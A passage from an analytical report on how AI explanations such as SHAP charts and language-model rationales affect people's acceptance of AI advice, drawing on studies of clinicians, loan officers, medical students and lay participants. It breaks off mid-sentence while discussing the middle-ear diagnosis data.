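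Expertise is a less convincing cause. It did matter in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube and colleagues, 2023), where physicians received correct diagnostic advice with or without marks on the image. Non-experts in the task benefited considerably from correct advice with these marks. Most of the clinicians who ordered blood were residents, which would fit this pattern. But the 11 faculty members changed their orders much more with SHAP than the residents did, and seniority made little difference in the prescribing experiment. The sonographers were novices at judging age by eye, and on average the explanations did not reliably help them.

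How researchers measured acceptance also affected what they could detect. The blood-ordering experiment recorded each clinician's decision before and after the advice, so it could show a small change in one person's decision. The prescribing experiment compared different doctors, whose ordinary disagreements hide such changes. In the scheduling experiment, a planner who found a suggestion slightly more convincing but still declined it counted as unchanged.

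How much the advice influenced people without an explanation also matters. Clinicians who saw no explanation moved only halfway towards the blood-ordering advice, which left plenty of room for a chart to increase acceptance. There was less room with the schedulers, who already accepted 74 per cent of suggestions, and the sonographers, who moved about two-thirds of the way towards the advice.

The two studies may have found much the same effect of adding an explanation, in which case none of these causes is needed. The weight of advice rose by 0.11 with SHAP in the blood-ordering experiment and by 0.06 with prototypes in the fetal-age study, a difference that could be due to chance. In the published summary of the blood-ordering experiment, the gain described as significant is for the clinical explanation, not for SHAP alone.

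### No effect or no detected effect

A p-value above 0.05 means that the data are compatible with no effect, but they may be equally compatible with a useful one. To show that an explanation makes no practical difference, researchers have to decide in advance on the smallest effect that would matter and then find that the confidence interval excludes anything larger.

The fetal-age study can't do this. Its published averages and standard deviations give a 95 per cent interval of about −0.16 to +0.28 for the change in weight of advice. That range includes the 0.11 rise seen with SHAP in the blood-ordering experiment, and a rise more than twice as large. The ten individual changes in accuracy give an interval from 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse. If a hospital decided that changes in weight of advice below 0.05 were unimportant, a study with the same variation and the same kind of test would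 need about 170 clinicians to narrow the interval to 0.05 on either side of its estimate.

The prescribing experiment is the best evidence that an explanation can add little, because it had the most participants and the averages with and without the explanation were almost identical for both drugs. But in the blood-ordering experiment, SHAP's apparent gain was about a fifth of the influence of the advice alone. A proportional gain in the prescribing experiment would have been roughly 20 millilitres of fluid per hour, which is within the wider of the two intervals calculated earlier.

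## Loan officers who chose not to see the explanation

In the experiments with doctors and sonographers, the researchers decided who saw an explanation. Workplace software may instead put the explanation behind a button and let the user decide. In the nurse-scheduling system with SHAP, for example, only about half the nurses looked at the explanations regularly. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, studied this choice with people who acted as loan officers for a private US lender. When their pay depended on loan repayment, they were keener to see the AI's prediction but less keen to see the reasons for it.

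### Real loans and two kinds of bonus

*Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) reports that Chan recruited 2,512 people online to review pairs of $10,000 loan requests from unemployed people who needed money for living expenses. In each pair, the AI put one borrower's risk of default below 10 per cent and the other's above 90 per cent. Participants could follow the AI and fund only the low-risk borrower, or override it and fund both.

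The loans were real, and a randomly selected participant's answers would determine what the lender did. Chan (2025), in *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, the public registration of the design, planned to exclude anyone who failed a question about this, along with suspected bots and people who failed an attention check. It also lists what differed between participants:

| What Chan varied | Versions |
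|---|---|
| Payment | Neutral, or "lender-aligned" (a bonus that depends on repayment) |
| Description of the two borrowers | Different race and gender, or an odd and an even phone number instead |
| Access to the prediction | Automatic for most participants, optional for about a quarter |
| Access to the explanation | Always, never, or optional |
| Hint before an optional explanation | None, that the AI might use financial factors, or that it might use demographics |
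| Content of the explanation | A vague description of the neural network, the same with SHAP results for financial factors, or the same with SHAP results for financial factors, race and gender |

Neutral participants received a fixed bonus of $0.50, while lender-aligned participants received $1.00 if the loan was repaid, according to Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the research. Someone with the second kind of bonus therefore had a reason to fund only the safer borrower. (Some summaries describe participants dividing one loan between two borrowers. That was the plan in Chan's registration of April 2025, before the design changed.)

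### What people did with the explanation, and who avoided it

Altiorem reports that people who learned the AI had penalized one of two borrowers for race or gender became 7.4 percentage points, or 40.6 per cent, more likely to treat the two equally. These figures imply a rise from about 18 to 26 per cent, so roughly three in four people still followed the AI after learning of the penalty.

Participants seem to have objected to how the AI reached its prediction, even if the prediction was right. Doubts about the AI's accuracy did not cause the change. Participants had also estimated how well the AI would perform, with money at stake, and the result stayed the same when Chan controlled for those estimates. An experimenter who scored the decisions by repayment alone would probably still count many of the overrides as underreliance.

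Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80 per cent of participants with a choice asked to see the risk scores, but only about 45 per cent asked for the explanation. Lender-aligned participants asked for the prediction more often than neutral ones. They were also 8.8 percentage points, or 19.5 per cent, more likely to skip the explanation, according to Altiorem. Those figures imply that about 45 per cent of neutral participants and 54 per cent of lender-aligned participants skipped it. The gap was about 10 points in a condition that drew attention to checking the AI for fairness.

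Chan interprets this as willful ignorance, or avoiding information because it would make a preferred choice harder to justify. A participant who wants the bonus can follow the AI with an easier conscience if she doesn't know that it penalized a borrower for his race. Once she has seen the explanation, she has to either give up some of the expected bonus or knowingly profit from the penalty.

### Other reasons for not looking

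A participant who wanted to finish quickly would have skipped both the prediction and the explanation. The repayment bonus had opposite effects on demand for the two, so it didn't simply make people less interested in information.

Lender-aligned participants may have thought the explanation wouldn't help them earn the bonus, but that was probably not their only reason for avoiding it. They were probably right that it wouldn't help, because one borrower was so much riskier than the other that the profitable choice was obvious. But the choice was just as obvious when Chan replaced race and gender with phone numbers, or presented the explanation as purely financial, and Chan reports that the gap between the two payment groups faded in both cases. The gap should have remained if participants avoided the explanation only because it wouldn't help them earn the bonus, or because they disliked reading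 explanations in general.

*When people rely on A.I. to avoid ethical challenges* (2026) quotes an earlier abstract in which the effect "disappeared" in these conditions. "Faded" is the safer word, because a small gap may remain for ordinary reasons. The registered design also divides about 2,500 people among many combinations of conditions, so some of these comparisons may use small groups.

The treatments don't rule out that lender-aligned participants had already decided to take the money and didn't care about the AI's reasons. They would then have no use for information about race, while neutral participants, who could be fair without losing money, might want it. This would produce the same gap, which would also fade when Chan removed race and gender. Comparing lender-aligned participants who had to see the explanation with those who never saw it would separate indifference from avoidance.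 If those who saw it overrode the AI more often, the information mattered to them. Altiorem's 7.4 points is a single figure for both payment groups, so it doesn't provide this comparison.

Other participants disapproved of people who chose not to look. They could pay one cent for each dollar they took from another participant's bonus, and they fined lender-aligned people who had accepted a biased recommendation 13.3 per cent of their earnings. The fines were 51 per cent higher for people who had chosen not to find out about the bias, presumably compared with people who had never had the chance. Deliberate ignorance therefore gave little protection from observers who knew about it, so if lender-aligned participants were protecting anything, it was more likely their opinion of themselves.

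Willful ignorance of this kind explains only the difference between the payment groups. If about 45 per cent of neutral participants also skipped the explanation, most of the skipping had other causes, and the main one may well be lack of interest.

### An explanation worth buying only with private information

People can also miss a useful explanation because they don't realise it would help them. In *Value of AI Explanations*, Chan (2025) registered another experiment, with a planned 1,000 participants. The task was to predict whether a past applicant had repaid a loan. The AI had labelled the applicant high-risk, and participants could bid for a one-line explanation naming the main feature behind the label.

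The bidding used the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method. Each participant states the most she would pay for the explanation, and the software draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than her bid, she buys at that price. Her bid determines whether she buys but not what she pays, so she does best by bidding what the explanation is worth to her.

Participants bid once without further information, then read a private note explaining that the applicant had spent his two-year employment gap in an accredited training programme and had not lost his job. In the AI's training data, such gaps usually meant dismissal. The note therefore undermines the high-risk label, but only if the gap was the main reason for the label.

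An invented example shows how much this can matter. Take 100 applicants with the high-risk label, all of whom spent their employment gap in training:

| Main reason for the label | Applicants | Defaulted | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment gap | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Heavy debts | 50 | 40 | 10 |

A participant earns $1 for each correct prediction. How many she gets right depends on what she knows:

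| What she knows | What she predicts | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| The label only | Default for everyone | 50 |
| The label and the explanation | Default for everyone, because she assumes that a gap means dismissal | 50 |
| The label and the note | The same for everyone, since she can't tell the two groups apart | 50 |
| The label, the explanation and the note | Repayment if the gap was the reason, default if debts were | 80 |

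The explanation increases her earnings only if she has the note. It then adds 30 correct predictions per 100 applicants, so she should be willing to pay up to 30 cents for each explanation. Her bid should therefore rise after she reads the note.

In the experiment, bids fell by 25.6 per cent. Chan calls this a failure of contingent reasoning, meaning that participants didn't work out what they would do in each possible case. They needed to realise that they should ignore the label if the explanation cited the gap and trust it otherwise. Many may have felt that they already knew enough from the note. After a short tutorial on the two cases, bids rose by 23.7 per cent.

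Everyone bid first without the note and then with it, so fading curiosity could explain some of the fall. But the participants who were given the tutorial also bid in that order, and their bids rose. The tutorial came close to telling them that the explanation was valuable, so their higher bids show that people can follow the reasoning with help, but not that they would apply it to a new applicant.

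This is a practical problem for Chen and colleagues' theory that an explanation of a model can help people judge its output only through what they already know. Chan's participants had the kind of knowledge the theory requires, but having it made them want the explanation less.

### A cause of acceptance outside the model

Two participants could see the same pair of borrowers and the same prediction, and both fund only the low-risk borrower, for different reasons. One has a fixed bonus and thinks the high-risk borrower couldn't cope with the debt. The other wants to earn her dollar bonus. SHAP would produce the same chart for both. The bonus is not an input to the model, so the chart can't include a bar for it, and even a perfectly faithful chart wouldn't explain why the second participant accepted the recommendation.

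A rough calculation shows how much avoiding the explanation could have raised acceptance. The bonus led 8.8 per cent of people to skip an explanation they would otherwise have seen. If they would have responded to it like the average participant, 7.4 per cent of them would have changed their decision, so skipping it raised acceptance by only about 0.7 percentage points. If all of them would have overridden the AI, skipping it raised acceptance by 8.8 points. Under the theory of willful ignorance, the effect should be larger than 0.7 points, because the people whom the explanation would have troubled had the most reason to avoid it. The bonus could also increase acceptance directly, among people who saw the penalty and followed the AI anyway.

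Who decides what the chart shows also matters. A lender that wanted its officers to accept more recommendations could show them only the financial factors, each with its correct SHAP value, and they would have no sign that race had affected the score.

### Officers with a job to keep

Chan's participants made their decision online, for a bonus of at most a dollar, with no manager or career to consider. Employed officers have much more at stake, but it isn't obvious how that would change their behaviour. An officer whose targets depend on repayment has a stronger motive to avoid the explanation, but if she expects an audit, she may open every explanation just to have a record of doing so. The choice between borrowers was also unusually clear, with one borrower's risk below 10 per cent and the other's above 90. When two applicants' risks are 45 and 55 per cent, an explanation is more likely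 to change which loan looks profitable, and a bonus for repayment could then make officers want to see it.

Field data support the wider claim that incentives affect how officers use AI advice. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (2026) analyses loans from a small-business lender whose officers decide on applications after seeing an AI's recommendation. Officers added more profit beyond what the AI's recommendations achieved when they collected and used more soft information, such as impressions from talking to an applicant. The private note in Chan's experiment is also soft information. Officers added less when their interests conflicted with the company's, when they were averse to algorithms and when they were mentally tired.

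Evaluating officers on both the number and the quality of the loans they approved made their soft information more valuable and reduced the harm from conflicting interests, but it also worsened the effects of algorithm aversion and fatigue. A bank therefore can't assume a better bonus scheme will improve every part of an officer's judgement. The research is about profits and doesn't test whether officers avoid explanations.

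Harvard Business Review's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (2026) describes a large German bank that researchers followed from 2019 to 2025. An AI system decided on loans, and officers could not override its decisions but had to justify them to customers. The system gave officers a few bullet points for each rejection, such as "unstable financial situation" for a customer with a steady income and no open loans.

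The officers read these explanations but often couldn't make sense of them. Many gave customers familiar banking reasons instead, such as a weak credit history, even when these did not reflect the AI's rules. They did this because they were afraid of looking incompetent, not for a bonus. Some customers noticed the confusion and moved to another bank.

### What lenders must disclose

Legal duties to explain mostly concern what a lender tells the applicant. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decision-making. Lawyers have disputed how much this covers. AlgoSoc, writing before the EU adopted its AI Act, cites an Advocate General's advisory opinion to the EU's highest court that it includes both the method of calculation and the reasons for a particular result.

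Article 86 of the AI Act is more explicit. It applies when an organisation bases a significant decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. An affected person who considers that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision (European Commission, *Article 86*). Systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness count as high-risk, according to Leaseurope, a leasing trade body. Kowalski (2026) explains in *AI Act* that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, involving a human doesn't change that classification.

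The date from which a refused applicant can use Article 86 is uncertain. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 August 2026 as the date the Act became generally applicable. A 2026 amendment, the AI Omnibus, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for systems such as credit scoring. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, as Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)* shows, so the general date seems to apply to it. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk, and without those rules there is little for the article to apply to.

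Many existing credit models may escape for longer. Under the European Union's amended text, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the Chapter III date only if the systems' design changes significantly afterwards. (Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.)

In the United States, lenders must give reasons when they refuse credit. According to Harvard Business Review, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reminded them in 2023 that these reasons must be "specific" and "accurate" even when an AI assisted the decision. A lender that takes its reasons from one run of SHAP could struggle to meet that standard, since the leading reasons for the German Credit applicant changed completely between runs.

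BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act should enable people to recognise when their rights have been violated. A lender could meet even this demanding standard by generating a letter after the decision, without the loan officer ever opening the explanation. The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but that requirement has been postponed.

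Chan wants companies to go further by requiring decision-makers to review and document explanations, and by supporting this with training and incentives. Compulsory viewing would stop officers from avoiding the information, but it might not change their decisions. About three-quarters of the participants who learned of the penalty for race or gender still followed the AI.

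## Explanations that win acceptance for right and wrong advice

An explanation can raise acceptance without improving decisions. Suppose a loan officer has to predict whether each of 100 applicants will repay, and the AI's advice is right for 80 of them. These invented figures show what might happen when the bank adds explanations:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted, out of 80 | 64 | 68 |
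| Wrong recommendations accepted, out of 20 | 12 | 16 |
| Acceptance | 76% | 84% |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 72% |

In a yes-or-no task, an officer who rejects wrong advice is automatically right, so his correct decisions are the right recommendations he accepts plus the wrong ones he rejects. He makes 72 correct decisions both without explanations (64 + 8) and with them (68 + 4). But his overreliance rises with explanations, because he accepts 80 per cent of the wrong advice instead of 60 per cent.

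Whether the extra acceptance pays off depends on how often the AI is right:

change in accuracy = a × (rise in acceptance of right advice) − (1 − a) × (rise in acceptance of wrong advice)

Here a is the share of advice that is right. In the example, the gain of 0.80 × 5 points equals the loss of 0.20 × 20 points, so accuracy stays the same. The same explanations would lower accuracy by 2.5 points if the AI were right 70 per cent of the time. If it were right 90 per cent of the time, they would raise accuracy by 2.5 points, so overreliance and accuracy can rise together.

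Bansal and colleagues reported in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Newer experiments mostly use explanations written by language models, which are easier to read than a bar chart and can be more persuasive.

### Narratives in three styles

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) varied how persuasively explanations were written. They asked 320 people online to judge either whether someone's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a class. Everyone saw predictions from the language model GPT-4o, about 70% of which were correct. A quarter of participants saw only the predictions. The others also saw explanations written in a neutral style, a persuasive style, or, in the words of the researchers' prompt, "a propaganda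 and logical fallacies style".

GPT-4o wrote the explanations from the facts of the case, not from SHAP or LIME values. It was instructed to give its answer first and then explain it, so the written reasons can't have produced the answer. The procedure also didn't check whether those reasons described how the model had reached it.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups (p = 0.44). Participants followed the prediction significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone. The further rise with the persuasive style was not significant, and reliance tapered off with the propaganda style, although the researchers had expected it to keep rising as the texts became more persuasive. One propaganda text described a 28-year-old manager as "a beacon of success and prosperity", so participants may have found it ridiculous.

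Marusich and colleagues then examined why higher reliance had not produced higher accuracy, and found that much of the increase in reliance came from cases in which the prediction was wrong. They had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the main results, but it matches the invented table. Reliance increased in these cases even though participants saw after every case whether they had been right.

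A language model can also turn SHAP values into a story. Marusich and colleagues cite an experiment by Martens and colleagues in which general users found such stories more convincing than the SHAP output alone in 93 per cent of cases. Users' understanding of the model also tended to improve greatly, but the stories did not affect whether they agreed with the model.

### Medical students and explained diagnoses

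Khanna, Wang and colleagues measured the gains and losses most clearly, in *AI Transparency Paradox*. They gave 257 Chinese medical students 15 cases each, with five possible diagnoses per case. The students divided 100 percentage points among the diagnoses, saw advice from GPT-4o and divided the points again. They earned more money when they put more points on the correct diagnosis. Half the students received only the advice, and the other half also received a clinical reason, for example that the patient's pain and blood count were typical of the recommended diagnosis.

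| Average probability given to the correct diagnosis | Without explanation | With explanation | Change, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (73% of cases) | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 |
| AI wrong (27% of cases) | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 |

The formula above gives a net gain of 3.3 points. The paper's abstract reports a gain of 4.3 and a loss of 4.6, which would produce a net gain of only about 1.9 points. The paper reports 3.2 elsewhere, so the table is probably more reliable than the abstract. Khanna and colleagues had predicted that the harm from explaining wrong advice would exceed the benefit from explaining right advice, but the table shows the reverse. Explanations improved the students' answers on average, so "paradox" is a strong word for the result.

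Explanations mainly harmed students who had started with the correct diagnosis and then received wrong advice. These students still assigned the correct diagnosis 36 per cent on average without an explanation, but only 21 per cent with one. Explanations mainly helped students who had started with a wrong diagnosis and received right advice, whose average rose from 75 to 88 per cent. In Schemmer's scheme, explanations seem to have increased correct AI reliance and reduced correct self-reliance.

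The researchers estimated how much the students trusted the advice by calculating how accurate the AI would have to be to justify each change of mind. A student might give all five diagnoses 20 per cent before the AI recommends one. If the AI is right 73 per cent of the time and its errors are spread evenly, she should raise the recommended diagnosis to 73 per cent. If she raises it to 88 per cent, she is treating the AI as 88 per cent accurate.

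| Accuracy implied by students' answers | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 84% | 88% |
| AI wrong | 76% | 79% |

When the AI's advice was right, the explanation added only about four points to students' overestimate of its accuracy. Students who saw no explanation already overestimated it by 11 points, compared with the 15 points that Khanna and colleagues emphasize for the explained AI.

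Explaining wrong advice led to a larger drop when the AI gave probabilities for several diagnoses (6.6 points) than when it named a single diagnosis (3.1 points). The researchers suggest that a fluent explanation may remove the doubt that a probability is meant to convey.

One proposal is to show explanations only when the AI's confidence is above a threshold, which is estimated to be worth 25 to 40 per cent more than always showing them. The formula supports this if confident advice is right more often. But none of the four groups of students tried such a system, and it would do little good with a model that is wrong when its confidence is high.

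*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), another study of doctors, found a similar combination of benefit and harm. In it, 46 physicians made 736 paired decisions about skin conditions, and the invitations did not mention that some of the model's answers and citations were wrong.

### Lay people, doctors and pictures of skin

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared a written explanation with something closer to SHAP and LIME. They asked 623 members of the public to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 12 photographs. Each person judged the photographs with one of four displays. One showed only the prediction and its confidence. The others added a heatmap of the areas that had contributed to the prediction, a set of similar images, or a text by the language model GPT-4V. The heatmap is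 a feature attribution for images. (*Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.)

| Change in lay people's accuracy, percentage points | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

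The written explanation produced the largest gain and the largest loss. The loss was larger than with the prediction alone, and the difference was statistically significant. The heatmap had little effect in either direction, which suggests that feature attributions may do less harm than fluent text simply because they persuade fewer people.

Averaged over all images, the written explanation still did better, because the researchers had chosen the images so that the AI was right for ten out of 12. The overall differences between the displays were not significant. With the same gains and losses as in the table, the text would do worse than the prediction alone only if the AI were right less than about 58 per cent of the time.

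Accepting the AI's answer was also a sensible policy for most participants. Someone who followed every prediction would have scored 83 per cent, while participants averaged 76 per cent with the AI's help. But these accuracy scores give equal weight to a missed melanoma and a false alarm, which a patient would not consider equally serious.

An image classifier made the diagnosis, and a separate model, GPT-4V, then wrote reasons for it. When the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, GPT-4V described the mole's uneven shape as a sign of melanoma. The shape was uneven, so a lay person who checked the photograph would have found that the description matched.

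The same team asked 153 primary care physicians to name skin conditions from photographs. Wrong predictions hardly changed the doctors' accuracy, whichever display they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected the doctors, but accuracy overstates this protection. The doctors' first answer, before they saw the AI's prediction, was right in only 11.5 per cent of cases, so their accuracy had little room to fall. It also would not change when a doctor replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis.

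The doctors' protection against wrong advice also seems to have depended on whether they gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. Xu and colleagues found that, with written explanations, the share of doctors who were never right when the AI was wrong was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's answer first. A hospital could avoid some of these errors by asking for the doctor's diagnosis before showing the AI's.

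### Helpful-sounding explanations and placebos

People may find an explanation most helpful when it hides an error. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants rated whether explanations helped them understand how an AI had reached its answer. They rated the AI's own reasoning traces lowest, with 56.5 per cent of responses calling them helpful, and gave the highest ratings to explanations that the researchers had generated separately after the answer. The better the explanations were at convincing people that an answer was right, the worse people became at spotting wrong answers. Explanations that people found unhelpful made them more suspicious, and most of the answers these explanations accompanied were wrong.

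A placebo explanation looks like a reason but contains no information. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) used something very close to one as a control in *Show me the evidence*. They showed 208 people an AI's verdicts on factual claims. As the explanation, some participants read reasons for the verdict, some read reasons for the AI's uncertainty, and the control group read a sentence that repeated the verdict and certainty score already on the screen.

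The control group rated that sentence 4.70 out of 7 for usefulness and reported using it in 34 per cent of their decisions. The real explanations scored 5.12 and 4.98. A SHAP chart that scores around 5 on such a scale may therefore owe much of its rating to its presence rather than its content.

### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

Explanations are easiest to justify when they let people check an answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI that was right 60 per cent of the time.

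| LSAT questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI's predicted probabilities | 47.0% |
| AI's prediction only | 48.5% |
| Explanations by experts | 55.5% |
| Explanations by a language model | 72.5% |

Participants accepted right answers most often (89.2 per cent) and rejected wrong ones most often (47.5 per cent) when they saw the language model's explanations. These explanations helped them tell good advice from bad, though they still failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes. No other kind of support helped people do better than the AI alone.

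Explanations have also helped specialists. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found that physicians did 7.2 per cent better with a language model's step-by-step reasoning than with its answer alone, and concluded that the reasoning helped the physicians identify and correct errors. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, explanations raised dermatologists' balanced accuracy, which weights each class equally, by 2.8 percentage points compared with an AI that gave no explanations.

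In 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that explanations can reduce overreliance when they make checking an answer take less effort than doing the task. On this view, people who accept advice without checking it may be making a reasonable decision about their time.

If, for example, one recommendation in five is wrong and the loan officer thinks avoiding a wrong decision is worth 30 minutes of work, then a check that catches every error is worth 0.2 × 30 = 6 minutes per application.

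| What he could do | Minutes it takes | Errors it catches | Minutes it is worth | Worth doing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work through the whole file | 10 | All | 6 | No |
| Read a bank statement that the explanation points to | 2 | All | 6 | Yes |
| Study an attribution chart | 1 | One in ten | 0.6 | No |

The chart is the quickest to read, but he would be right to skip it because it helps him catch so few errors. An explanation has to help people find errors as well as be quick to read.

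Warren and colleagues' experiment provides some support for the idea that people check more when checking takes less effort. Participants could click to open the two documents behind each verdict without leaving the page, and 64 per cent opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that supplied links to outside sources, only 10 to 28 per cent of people followed them. The experiments differed in other ways, but convenience probably explains part of the gap.

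Explanations also replaced some of this checking. In the control group, 83 per cent opened every document, compared with 55 and 57 per cent in the groups with real explanations. That could have made people easier to mislead, yet they did not follow wrong verdicts significantly more often:

| Verdicts followed | Repeated verdict | Reasons for verdict | Reasons for uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 73% | 76% | 71% |
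| AI wrong | 36% | 39% | 32% |

The real explanations quoted the documents, so a suspicious reader knew where to look. Participants could also choose to "do more research" instead of answering, so they could decline advice more easily than an officer with a queue of applicants can.

People who used the documents more reported less trust in the AI (r = −0.29). *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis that reprints the experiment, calls the trust questionnaire a measure of subjective reliance and adds that participants followed the AI less often when they used the documents. Participants decided for themselves when to look, and one wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". These results therefore don't show that evidence makes people sceptical.

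The published correlations also conflict. Across all participants, people with higher trust scores followed the AI more often (r = 0.425, the source of the 18 per cent figure in the first section), but the reported correlation within each of the three groups is negative. Average trust did not differ significantly between the groups, so the two results can hardly both be correct, and one may have the wrong sign.

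### What a feature attribution lets someone check

An attribution is most useful for checking when it directs someone to an input that might be wrong. The refused applicant's chart shows the missed payment as the largest contribution, so the officer can look up that record first. If it is a clerical error, he can correct it and run the model again. Starting there could save him most of the work of checking all twenty inputs. An input that should not affect the decision, like the snow behind the wolves, can be just as easy to spot.

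When the inputs are correct and plausible, someone reading a SHAP chart has nothing to check. Imagine 100 applicants who all have a missed payment, low savings and a large loan. The model gives each a default risk of 0.80, and SHAP produces the same chart for all of them. If the model's estimate is accurate, about 20 would repay and 80 would default, but even an expert could not use the charts to tell the two groups apart.

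An LSAT explanation is different because the answer follows from the text of the question, so a reader who works through the argument can find the faulty step without trusting the AI. A loan applicant's file doesn't determine whether she will repay, and a stranger's age and job don't determine his income. This difference may be why written explanations improved accuracy on the LSAT but not in Marusich and colleagues' experiment. It can't be the only reason, since the medical students' cases also contained the evidence for the diagnosis, and explanations of wrong advice still misled the students. A reader also needs enough knowledge to judge the argument.

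In text, attributions can highlight the words behind a verdict, but they don't show how those words support it. Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which such highlights had little effect on people's ability to judge claims but could lead them to rely on advice that was demonstrably wrong.

People may sense that an attribution chart gives them little to check. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked 283 people to predict which university students would drop out. Participants gave a first answer, saw the AI's suggestion and answered again. Three of the four groups also saw how much each input had influenced the suggestion, shown as coloured highlights, a bar chart or a text. The researchers used SHAP to calculate the values for the charts and texts.

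In 44.8 per cent of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation. One explanation contained a hidden instruction to pick the wrong answer, and 87 per cent of those who had passed an ordinary attention check missed it. That figure overstates how often people ignored the explanations, because the instruction appeared in the easiest case, where every participant had already chosen the correct answer and the AI agreed. In general, people took only about half as long over their second answer when the AI agreed with their first.

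The format of the explanation made a large difference to how long people spent on their second answer. Compared with people who saw no explanation, those shown highlights took 1.9 times as long, those shown a bar chart 3.2 times and those shown a text 4.0 times. Final accuracy was 75 per cent for answers given in under two seconds but 67 per cent for those that took more than 20 seconds, perhaps because people spent longer on difficult cases.

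Participants' accuracy rose from 65.5 per cent before the AI's suggestion to 72.3 per cent afterwards. Spillner and colleagues infer that participants learned something useful from even a glance at the suggestions and explanations. But the suggestions alone could account for the rise, because the AI was right 73 per cent of the time and the accuracy figures include the group that saw no explanation.

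## Middle-ear diagnoses: using SHAP to model who accepts advice

Researchers can also use SHAP to study the people who receive the advice. They record many decisions to accept or reject an AI's recommendations, train a second model to predict those decisions, and run SHAP on that model. Its inputs might be a doctor's seniority and the type of disease, and its output is the predicted chance that the doctor accepts. This seems to offer a way to learn why people follow recommendations, which a SHAP chart of the AI that gives the advice can't show.

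For *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) collected the kind of data such a model needs, though they did not train one or use SHAP. Thirteen clinicians in Seoul judged whether each of 100 eardrum photographs showed a perforation, fluid behind the eardrum, or neither. Three months later they judged the same photographs in a new order, this time with the AI's diagnosis on the screen but no confidence score or explanation.

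In 499 of the 1,300 assessments, the clinician's first diagnosis differed from the AI's. The researchers counted the AI's diagnosis as accepted if the clinician's second diagnosis matched it, which happened in 79.2 per cent of these cases.

| | Professors (3) | Senior residents (5) | Junior residents (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements with the AI | 76 | 187 | 236 |
| AI's diagnosis accepted | 65.8% | 84.0% | 79.7% |
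| Accuracy without the AI | 78.7% | 65.0% | 54.4% |
| Accuracy with the AI | 89.7% | 93.8% | 86.6% |

A model trained on the 499 decisions, with rank as an input, would probably predict lower acceptance for professors. SHAP would then give a professor's rank a negative attribution. This attribution would describe the model correctly, but it wouldn't show that seniority makes doctors reject advice.

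### Seniority as a stand-in for confidence

Suppose that acceptance depends only on how confident doctors are in their first diagnosis. Confident doctors accept the AI's diagnosis 50 per cent of the time and unsure doctors 90 per cent, whatever their rank. Professors are confident in 60 per cent of cases and residents in 20 per cent. Their acceptance rates are then:

- Professors: 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 90% = 66%
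- Residents: 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 90% = 82%

These invented rates are almost the same as the real ones, 65.8 per cent for professors and 81.6 per cent for the two groups of residents combined. Yi and colleagues did not measure confidence, so we can't tell from their data whether confidence accounts for the difference.

If a model has rank as its only input, it will predict 66 per cent for professors and 82 per cent for residents. With equal numbers of both in the background data, the base value is 74 per cent, and SHAP attributes −8 points to being a professor and +8 to being a resident. If the researchers add confidence as an input, the model can predict 50 or 90 per cent without using rank. Interventional SHAP then gives rank zero. (Conditional SHAP would still give it −4 points for a confident professor, because rank and confidence are correlated.)

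A hospital that saw only the first chart might send its professors on a course about working with AI. The course would include unsure professors, who already accept 90 per cent of the advice, and leave out confident residents, who accept only half of it.

Seniority has no direct effect in this example, but it could have an indirect one. If years of practice make doctors more confident, seniority lowers acceptance through confidence. If instead confident doctors are more likely to become professors, seniority has no effect at all. Both explanations would produce the same acceptance rates and the same SHAP chart.

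### Different cases for different doctors

Professors and residents also disagreed with the AI about different photographs. The AI was wrong about five of the 100, and professors, who made fewer mistakes of their own, had proportionally more disagreements in which the AI was wrong. The published counts don't give the exact numbers, but they imply these ranges:

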